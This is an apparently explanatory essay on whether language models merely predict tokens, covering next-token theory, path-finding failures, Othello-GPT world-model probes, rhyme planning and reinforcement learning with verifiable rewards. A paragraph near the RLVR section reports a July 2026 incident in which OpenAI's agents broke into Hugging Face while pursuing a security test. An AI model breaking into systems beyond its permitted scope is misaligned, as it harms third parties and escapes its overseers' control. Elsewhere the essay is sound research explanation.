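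The detective example has the same weakness as Williamson's geometry puzzle. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens, one of them is the criminal's name, and there are five suspects. A model that cannot tell who did it gives each suspect a probability of 0.20, for a loss of 1.61 on that token. A model that has solved the case has a loss near zero. Solving the murder therefore lowers the average loss over the novel by only 0.000016. Training does favour a model that can solve the murder, but a model could achieve an excellent average loss without ever solving a case. It might also predict the name without solving the case, by picking the least likely suspect or because a review in its training data gave away the ending.

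Sutskever's argument works better as a claim about a trend. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common facts, much of the remaining loss comes from tokens that depend on something harder, so further progress has to come from predicting those tokens better. That is a reason to expect a very good predictor to have some understanding, but we can't infer from it how much or of what. Sutskever said in 2023 that unreliability was the biggest obstacle to making the networks useful. The Yale Review quotes him as saying later that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

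### What a perfect predictor would achieve

Cao and Vempala proved a more precise version of this idea in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025). They assume that training makes the loss as small as possible, and they replace "understands" with a test that a computer could run.

A language model counts as indistinguishable from its training text, at a chosen level ε, if no checking program has an "advantage" greater than ε in telling the two apart. The program is given a document the model has not seen, cut off at some point, along with the next *k* tokens, which come either from the document or from the model. It applies a fixed rule, such as that each line of a calculation must follow from the one before, and flags the tokens if they break it. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's tokens and how often it flags the document's, averaged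 over all the places where the cut could fall. If it flags 9% of the model's continuations and 2% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.07.

The definition covers only checkers within set limits on size, running time and window of *k* tokens. These limits matter because a crude model that picks each word based only on the previous two can produce text that looks fine three words at a time, but a checker that examines four or more words soon detects the problem.

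Cao and Vempala prove that minimising the next-token loss is enough to produce a model that passes, without training it against any checker. They suppose that some checker has an advantage α and use that checker to improve the model. They multiply the probability of every continuation it flags by e^(−α), then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The resulting model is slightly larger, and its average loss is lower by at least α²/(4*k*), where *k* is the window length in tokens. For an advantage of 0.1 and a window of ten tokens, this bound is 0.00025.

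So if the best model of the next size up has almost the same loss as the current one, no such checker can exist. The loss starts at a finite value and never goes below zero, so it can't keep falling by a fixed amount, and a slightly larger model would do noticeably better at only a limited number of sizes. If the size is chosen at random from a long enough range, the model has at least a 90% chance of passing.

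This shows that learning one token at a time can produce text that is coherent beyond adjacent words. If a small program can check a derivation in algebra, then a model at the minimum of its training loss writes derivations that pass the check about as often as those in its training text. If 5% of the derivations in the training text contain errors, about 5% of the model's should too.

The theorem concerns recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a working memory forward, whereas most current language models are transformers. It also assumes that training has found the lowest possible loss over all the text that might have come from the same source. Real training adjusts the weights in small steps, using a limited sample, and Cao and Vempala leave open how large the sample would have to be. The guarantee is also an average. If a model named the wrong criminal in every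 detective novel, a checker with a window of twenty tokens that looked only for this mistake would have an advantage of at most 0.0002, since very few windows contain the name, and the model could still pass at ε = 0.01.

Running time is another problem. The network in the proof goes through every possible continuation of *k* tokens, and GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 2.5 billion continuations of just two tokens. For some texts, there is probably no shortcut. The writer of "8,633 = 89 × 97" could have started with the two primes and multiplied them, but a model that has seen only "8,633 =" has to find them. Computer scientists believe that nobody can do this in a reasonable time if the primes are large enough, although anyone can check the answer.

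Predicting a text can therefore be harder than writing it. In *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel suggested to Sutskever that next-token prediction might at best match human performance. Sutskever disagreed, and the primes example shows that the objective does not limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote the text. It also shows that a model may never get that far, even when the objective clearly rewards it.

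### A simple task that training fails to teach

Training can fall short even when a problem is easy. Critics such as LeCun have warned that errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this is a failure to carry out a plan, and that software that checks the output and backtracks might fix it. They are more concerned that training may never produce an accurate predictor.

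They designed a path-finding puzzle to show how this can happen. Here is a small version. Three separate paths lead out from node 7:

- 7, 12, 45, 3
- 7, 31, 8, 60
- 7, 22, 54, 19

The prompt lists the nine links between neighbouring nodes in random order instead of showing the paths like this, and the task is to find the path from 7 to 60. The easy method is to work backwards. Only 8 leads to 60, only 31 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 31, so the answer is 7, 31, 8, 60.

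During training, the model always sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, a method known as teacher forcing. After "7, 31", it can predict 8 without planning, by finding the link that starts at 31 and copying the other end. It can predict 60 after 8 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

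Once the model has learned the trick, its loss on the later tokens is almost zero, and it learns nothing more from them. Only the choice between 12, 31 and 22 remains, where guessing gives a loss of 1.10. To choose correctly, the model has to assemble the whole backward search at once. One faulty step leads the search to an arbitrary node, so a nearly correct method scores no better than guessing, and training provides no signal for improving it. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, there would be 100,000 combinations to try.

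Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 such puzzles, including a small transformer, a large GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, which has a different design. The models learned to answer the training puzzles perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, they did no better than picking a path at random, about 50% with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. But when the task was to write the path backwards from the goal, even models trained from scratch could solve it. So the models were capable of solving the puzzles, but the original order of the tokens kept them from learning how.

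This doesn't contradict the theorem. A tiny program can check whether a path ends at the right node, so by Cao and Vempala's reasoning a better predictor must exist. The models had fitted their training puzzles but still had substantial loss on new ones, a gap that the theorem assumes does not exist.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction has the same structure. A novelist may have to decide on a backstory before inventing the conflict it later resolves, even though the reader meets the conflict first. They conjecture that a model trained on finished novels would learn to write resolutions that follow from the preceding pages but not to plan for them, so it would force contrived endings onto arbitrary conflicts. They acknowledge that this is hard to test. If they are right, Sutskever's example is the most favourable case for prediction, because all the clues come before the criminal's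 name, whereas the novelist has to choose the criminal before planting the clues.

Later work suggests that the failure is real but narrow. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reproduced it, with next-token training stuck at 50%, and then tried branching trees in which the previous step doesn't reveal the next. Ordinary next-token training began to teach planning on these trees, though training on several future tokens at once worked better. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, and the network solved close to 100% of the original type of puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan also note that their models had no chance to write out the backward search before choosing a first step. Earlier research found that showing a model such intermediate steps can let it learn problems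 it otherwise couldn't.

The most surprising follow-up, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), kept the next-token objective. It used a single graph for all the training examples, so that the model could memorise the links instead of reading them in the prompt. The researchers trained the model on individual links and three quarters of the paths, then asked it for the first step of paths it had never seen. Accuracy was as high as 100% in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. This held even when the path training covered only the first step, which the earlier models had failed to predict.

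A bare list of links would not make this easy, because the model would have to follow up to ten of them internally. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the network had instead placed the two ends of each path close together in its internal representation, although they had never appeared together as a link. This happened even in networks trained only on links. Such a representation goes beyond recording which items occurred side by side, which is what people usually mean by "mere association". The researchers tested and rejected several obvious explanations, such as the network lacking room to store a plain list. The evidence comes from artificial graphs, and they say that results on similar reasoning in ordinary language have been mixed.

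### Why the trained model has to be examined

The sceptical inference fails because its second premise is false. To rescue it, a sceptic would have to identify a particular limit, as Bachmann and Nagarajan did. The inference from good prediction to understanding is stronger. It is reasonable to expect that a model with a very low loss has learned much of the structure behind the text. But we can't infer what a particular network has learned from what a perfect predictor would need, because training may end before the network gets that far, find a shortcut, or produce good average performance while missing the cases that matter.

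The path-finding results show how little we can predict from the training objective alone about what a model will learn. Next-token training failed when the graph was in the prompt but succeeded when the graph was in the weights. Few people would have expected this from a description of the task, and the research that found it has not yet fully explained it.

Millière and Buckner therefore want researchers to test trained models on unfamiliar, carefully controlled problems and to study the internal mechanisms that produce the answers. They accept that researchers can often trace an ability to the training data afterwards. If a model has read thousands of chess games, it is not so mysterious that it can suggest plausible moves, but we still don't know whether it learned the rules or memorised common sequences of moves. To find out, we could give the model a position that appears in none of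 those games, or look inside it for some record of where the pieces are.

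## What the model computes before each token

Researchers have looked for a record of the board inside networks that learned games from lists of moves, most famously Othello. Similar work has since shown how networks track variables through a program, select a rhyme in advance and compute where to end a line.

While a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input. Anything the model works out about a sentence or a game before it assigns probabilities to possible next tokens has to be somewhere in the activations. The activations aren't labeled, so finding this information takes some effort.

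### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers can look for information in a model's activations by training a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact from them. Millière and Buckner give the example of grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", because the subject is "keys", not "cabinet". Researchers train the probe on activations from many sentences, each labeled by whether its subject is singular or plural, and then test it on new sentences. If the probe is nearly always right, the activations contain information about the subject's number.

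Even if a probe can read information from a model's internal state, the model may not use that information. You can tell from a fridge's hum whether the motor is running, but the hum doesn't keep the milk cold. A probe can also detect something other than what it was meant to detect. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model internally marks a statement as true. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes did worse than chance. They had apparently learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

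To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change its activations partway through the calculation and compare the output with what the model would otherwise have produced. When Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number, for example, models became worse at matching verbs to subjects. Crude damage to the activations might have a similar effect, so the evidence is most convincing when the change produces a specific new answer that the researchers predicted.

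The same distinction matters for the term "world model". Millière and Buckner use it in a minimal sense, to mean internal states whose relations to one another match the relations in some domain, when the system's success depends on that match. A probe can detect the match, but showing that the system's success depends on it requires an intervention.

### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To work out which moves are legal, a player has to know the colours of discs all over the board, including some that have changed several times.

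*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) trained a small network on records of Othello games. Each token was the square played in one move, such as A4. The network, Othello-GPT, was not given the board or the rules. The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to imitate. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorised the games, the researchers trained another version without all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

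They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, misclassified more than 20% of squares. A more flexible probe misclassified only 1.7%. On an untrained network, the flexible probe was wrong about a quarter of the time, which suggests that it was not computing the board by itself.

To test whether the network used this internal board, Li and colleagues took a game in progress and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from white to black. The network then predicted the moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Its original predictions would have had 2.68 errors on the altered boards. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could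 reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network could not have learned which moves are legal on those boards by memorizing games in which they occurred.

The linear probe had failed because of how the researchers labelled the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the labels swap after every turn. A linear probe can read the board with those labels, so there is much less reason to suspect that the probe, rather than the network, works out the state of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

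### How good the map is

However, Millière and Buckner describe later research suggesting that Othello-GPT works out the board using many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than a single consistent method. It seems to add up the results of these rules into an answer that is usually right.

Working out the board from a collection of rules makes Othello-GPT less like a person who has grasped how the game works, but the interventions still show that the model uses the resulting board to make its predictions. The approach may also be sensible for a network like this. With only eight layers, the network cannot replay a game of up to 60 moves one at a time, so it has to work out many squares at once from whatever clues are available. But the collection can fail in positions where none of its rules fits.

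A model with such failures could still make legal moves at a high rate. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

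They therefore devised two stricter tests. If two different sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should identify continuations that are legal in one but not the other. They applied these tests to Othello-GPT and to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan trips, based on taxi records. They also tested detours, sometimes replacing the model's move or turn with a different legal one, and counted how often the model still produced a valid game or route.

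| Training data | Same position treated alike | Different positions told apart | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 27% | 66% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| Manhattan, random routes | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes looked excellent by the usual standards. It found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. But it had never needed to recover from a wrong turn in training, and it nearly always failed when detours were forced on one turn in ten. The network trained on random routes handled detours much better, but the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its directions included streets with impossible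 orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

Random data probably helps because it covers positions that good players and sensible drivers avoid. But the random datasets were also much larger, so some of the difference may come from the amount of data. Othello-GPT trained on 20 million random games but only about 110,000 championship games.

A network that predicts well may still be unable to apply what it has learned to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law depends on the two masses and the distance between them, but its answers were poor. The formulas that best fitted those answers made no physical sense, and each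 new sample of solar systems produced a different one. Perhaps it isn't surprising that a network can predict orbits accurately without Newton's law, since Kepler did too.

The same researchers retrained an Othello network to reconstruct the board. It often got the colour of some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its faulty board frequently matched those on the real board. They concluded that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

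However, they found that a transformer already trained to predict Othello moves could learn to judge which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. This judgment requires more information about the board than predicting legal moves does. So the first network had learned something it could reuse, even though its map of the board had gaps.

### Preparing for later tokens

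It is odd that Othello-GPT keeps track of squares that don't affect the next move at all. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by separating three ways in which training can shape the activations at a given token:

- They help to predict the very next token.
- The network can look back at them when it predicts later tokens, so training also adjusts them to be useful then. This is called pre-caching.
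- The network uses the same weights at every token, so a calculation that it learned because it helps in one place also runs in places where it doesn't.

The researchers retrained an Othello network and measured how much each of these effects contributed. The direct effect of training to predict the next token made the network more likely to record squares that affected which moves were legal next. For the other squares, this direct effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two effects were positive. The network therefore recorded those squares too, though less reliably, which accounts for the gaps that Vafa and colleagues found.

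Rofin and colleagues also trained small models on simple children's stories and blocked pre-caching in some of the models. Blocking it raised the average loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so the typical probability given to the correct token fell from about 8% to less than 4%. The blocked models still learned simple grammar about as well as the others. So even plain next-token training favors computing things that the network will only need later. This need not involve planning, since keeping track of what has happened in a story is also useful later.

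Nothing suggests that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to look several moves ahead. The best-known evidence of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ends with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, its activations contained features, or recognisable patterns, for words that could end that line, including "rabbit".

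Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a "green" feature, it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though this didn't rhyme. The interventions worked at the line break but not at other points. A model that looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word would not have behaved like this.

Later studies suggest that such planning is less common than the example might imply. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for it in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families of open models. In all three, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the end of the previous line, and the signal was stronger in larger models. Probes alone would have suggested planning in all three families, but interventions showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information.

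The information may be there simply because neighbouring tokens have much in common. A topic or sentence structure that helps predict the next word often helps predict the one after it. Rofin and colleagues found support for this in Gemma 2, another open model. The features that mattered most to later predictions were less useful for reading off the coming tokens than the features that mattered to the next prediction.

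*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* therefore sets a stricter standard. Under it, a model plans a word only if an internal representation of that word helps cause both the word and the earlier text that makes the word fit. Some models met this standard in simple cases. For instance, a feature for "accountant" made them write "an" rather than "a", and removing the feature changed what they wrote. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

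The researchers found more planning when they pushed a model towards a particular word. *What's the plan?* (2026) similarly found that changing activations in advance could steer many models towards a rhyme in "-ight", or towards "whale" as the answer to a question. These results show that models can write towards a target they are given, but they are weaker evidence that models normally set their own.

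Anthropic has also studied how Claude decides where to put line breaks in text with lines of a fixed width. A line break is itself a token, so this decision is next-token prediction. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains, even though it reads tokens of varying lengths rather than individual characters, and compare that count with the line's width.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the model represents the possible character counts along a coiled curve in six dimensions, and it compares quantities by rotating such curves. Using a separate feature for each count would take about 100 features for a line of 100 characters. With a single feature that grows with the count, the model could not distinguish or compare the values precisely enough.

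No token in the text states the count, so the model has to calculate it. This is a clear example of a network that learned a calculation because it helps predict a token. Scott Alexander takes it as support for his view that an AI's internal processes probably amount to a world model, "the same as yours". It is weak evidence for that view, because counting characters is a narrow skill and we can infer little from it about what a model has learned about tigers.

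### A general procedure and the shortcuts beside it

If a model contained only associations, each step of its computation would depend on the particular words or numbers involved. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, found a procedure that works whatever they are. They trained a small transformer on short programs, each of which ended by asking for the value of one variable. Here is a simplified example:

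- a = 5
- m = 2
- c = a
- t = m
- x = c

To find the value of x, the model has to trace x to c, c to a, and a to 5, while ignoring m and t. The real programs had 16 such lines and chains of up to four steps.

At first the model learned only to answer with a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then started to copy the number from the first or second line, which raised accuracy to 56% because long chains tended to start near the top. Much later in training, accuracy rose sharply again, and the finished model answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

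To see how it did this, the researchers ran each program alongside a copy that differed only in the number at the start of the chain. They then put activations from the copy into the original run, one place at a time. If the model's answer changed to the other number, that place was carrying the value. This let them follow the value along the chain from line to line, through successive layers of the network. They also found where the network stored digits and variable names. Swapping only those parts of the activations had the predicted effect in 92% of cases for digits and 87% for names.

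The procedure is the same whether the variable is called x or q and whether its value is 5 or 8. But the network kept its earlier shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the finished model usually still copied it from there, and it used the general procedure only where the shortcut would have failed. Wu and colleagues argue that the model built its general solution on top of the shortcut instead of replacing it.

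In models trained on ordinary text, logical reasoning can conflict with stored knowledge. For example, the argument "all mammals can fly, all whales are mammals, so all whales can fly" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but whales can't fly. Millière and Buckner report evidence from Kim and colleagues that language models can form a circuit (a part of the network that does a particular job) that handles such arguments regardless of their subject. However, knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override the circuit when the conclusion is unbelievable.

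People make the same kind of mistake. Lampinen and colleagues found that language models, like people, reason more accurately when the logic agrees with what they already know, and that models are less confident about the problems that take people longer. The mistake therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the rule, any more than it does in a person. But even if researchers find a general procedure inside a model, the model may not follow it when the subject is familiar.

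### From small networks to large language models

The experiments on small networks are good evidence against the claim that a next-token predictor can contain only associations. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and Othello-GPT and the variable-following network are both counterexamples. The experiments provide much less evidence about what a particular large language model contains. Othello has a few fixed rules and 64 squares, and 20 million random games cover it far more evenly than any collection of text could cover the world.

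People also write for a purpose, so ordinary text resembles championship games and taxi routes more than random moves. If training on purposeful data, and not just on too little data, caused the poor results in those experiments, that is another reason to expect a language model's picture of the world to be uneven.

Some tests on large models fit this expectation. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues settled the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it treated further statements consistently in only 21% of cases. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the remaining positions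 were poor, although all three had surely read about Newton's law of gravity many times. Much stronger models have appeared since.

Researchers have also found some general mechanisms in language models. Feng and Steinhardt, whose work Millière and Buckner describe, found that language models can attach the same abstract label to a thing and its properties to keep track of which property belongs to which thing. But studies like this need access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. The 2026 work on pre-caching used a version of Gemma 2 with only 2 billion weights, and the largest Gemma-3 model that Ma and Rui studied has 27 billion. Their results, positive or negative, may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

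It is no longer reasonable to say that language models only associate words. Calling their abilities "association" gives no reason to expect them to be limited if the word covers everything a network learns from text, including a rule for following variables that works for any variable and any value. It is more defensible to say that models rely on shortcuts much of the time, even when they also have a better method. How often they do so probably varies by model and task, so it has to be measured.

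## How rewards change what the model is trained to do

Othello-GPT learned only from existing game records. The models behind current chatbots and agents also learn from text they write themselves, above all through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts a task several times, a checker marks each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The checker is usually a simple program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against a set of tests.

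### Two objectives

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to the text y after the text x. Prediction training adjusts the weights to maximise

- the average of log P(next token | text so far), over text that people have already written.

RLVR adjusts the same weights to maximise

- the average of r(x, y), over tasks x and responses y that the model has just written.

Here r(x, y) is the reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets it to 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The average reward on a task is therefore the probability that the model gets it right.

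Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer a question give the same wrong answer, and 30% give the right one. Let p be the probability that the model gives the right answer. Its average loss on these texts is −0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p), which is lowest, at 0.61, when p is 0.3. A model that was right 90% of the time would have a loss of 1.64, so prediction training would make it give the wrong answer more often. Changing the sampling temperature doesn't help much. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer would come up only 16% of the time, and a routine that always picked the most probable token would always be wrong. A base model can do better if the context separates good sources from bad ones, for instance if right answers appear mostly in textbooks and the prompt reads like a textbook.

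Under RLVR, the average reward is p, so any increase in p raises it, and the best value is 1. The split in the training text now matters only as a starting point. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares attempts with one another. If the model answers ten times and is right three times, the average reward is 0.3. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.46, which gives each right answer a score of 1.53 and each wrong one −0.65. The training program then makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these scores, and collects new attempts.

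This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, all the scores are zero, and the model learns nothing. A model that is right 1% of the time will fail all eight of eight attempts 92% of the time. The result also depends on the checker. If the answer key contained the popular mistake, RLVR would move p towards 0 just as efficiently.

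### Copying moves and choosing them

In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) compares two chess programs. One has learned from a large database of grandmaster games and, in a new position, plays the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other is an idealised engine that has explored every possible game and plays the move with the best chance of winning. Both produce one move at a time, but it would be strange to call the second a "next-move predictor", since its moves are not meant to match any record.

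The comparison with an idealised chess engine shows how the objectives differ, but it makes RLVR look more thorough than it is. RLVR explores only a handful of attempts at each task, all of which the model was already fairly likely to write. It is more like a player who studied grandmaster games for years and then practised, keeping whatever won. The comparison with the engine leaves out the open question of how far such a player can get beyond the grandmasters.

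Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that current models search for paths to answers. This fairly describes training, where the program tries many responses and reinforces those that succeed. It is less clearly true of a model in use, which may just write down a path that training has already made likely, although it can also try one approach in writing and abandon it for another. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the more modest claim that after reinforcement learning a model's outputs are no longer pure predictions and "also have a quality of steering".

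Eryk Salvaggio's *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay in Cybernetic Forests, discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to succeed in a security test. Salvaggio agrees that engineers can make a model favour words in ways that don't reflect its training text, but concludes that "the mechanism stays the same". On his account, RLVR rewards words that tend to lead to checkable answers. Words such as "perhaps" do this by leaving many continuations open, which keeps the text going until it reaches something the checker accepts. The model then repeats the same forms of text everywhere, even when someone asks whether to go to the barber today or tomorrow.

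In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that scores rose when they accepted a correct result in any of a model's boxed answers, so some apparent errors had been errors of presentation. They therefore attribute part of the gain from short RLVR runs to models learning to present answers in the form the checker expects.

But Salvaggio also says that the model is still parroting and that engineers have only manipulated the data it parrots. This doesn't fit the toy case. Nobody has altered the texts, which still give the wrong answer 70% of the time. The model stops giving that answer because a checker rejected it. If "parroting" includes repeating one's own successful attempts, it also describes a pianist who practises a passage until it comes out right.

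People make four claims when they say a model "just generates tokens". RLVR makes only one of them false, the claim that the model was trained only to predict tokens. It doesn't prove that a model can reason, since a company can offer rewards for solving problems without the model ever learning to solve them.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

McGoldrick writes that RLVR lets a model learn from ideas never seen in its training data. Yue and colleagues tested a similar claim and concluded that RLVR mostly made the models in their study better at finding solutions they could already produce.

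Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 16%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If RLVR raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

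Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR-trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the working for the hardest school arithmetic problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt was correct throughout. Training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model did extend what it could solve.

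Cai and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model needed slightly more than 32 attempts to solve and ten slightly too hard for it to solve in 256 attempts. They trained it on a stronger model's solutions to these 20 problems, which supplied new methods, and then applied RLVR, which strengthened those methods. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

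*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, by Bangera and Gupta (2026), looks for changes inside the network. They followed a model with 1 billion weights through 13 stages of RLVR on school arithmetic. They planted mistakes in its reasoning steps, such as adding 3 to one of the numbers, and trained probes to detect them from the activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes for that mistake scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every stage, with no trend. Another probe could tell early stages from late ones at the final answer (0.93) but hardly at all during the steps before it. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its reasoning.

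That is a lot to conclude from a small change. Pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there may not have been much new reasoning to detect, and recognising planted errors is only one part of arithmetic. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Bangera and Gupta take the initial 94.5% as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but the earliest version they measured had been trained with RLVR for 200 steps.

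Chen and colleagues argue that a model can gain new abilities even while its pass@256 falls. They trained a 7-billion-weight model and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Much of this loss came late. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

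Chen and colleagues think most of the training effort goes to the wrong problems. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its chance of solving it in 256 attempts is already almost 1. More practice on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it makes the model's attempts more alike, which hurts it on other problems. So Chen and colleagues tried training only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight. GRPO subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, so eight equal failures would have produced no training signal. Chen and colleagues instead gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, which made the failed attempts less likely and others more likely. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

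A sceptic can still say that the base model could have solved these problems given more attempts. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. No number of failures can prove that its chance of success is zero, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. "Already present in the base model" therefore has to mean that the base model can solve the problem within some practical number of attempts.

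Controlling what a model learned beforehand helps show that an ability is new. *Primitives and Paths*, by Qu (2026), describes an experiment in which Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). RLVR then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite result on chains of algebra problems. Models that could solve each part but had seen no chains did not improve.

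Qu's own experiment suggests how both results could be right. It uses two operations on five-digit strings: F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Qu gave three small models different amounts of preparation, then trained them all with the same RLVR on problems that combined two to four operations. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded before and after RLVR.

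| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

After learning F and G separately, all three models could perform each operation almost perfectly, yet none solved any test problems in 64 attempts. RLVR helped only Gemma. Qu later found in the logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RLVR began. Those few successes were apparently enough for RLVR to start improving the model, while the other two models had no successes to learn from.

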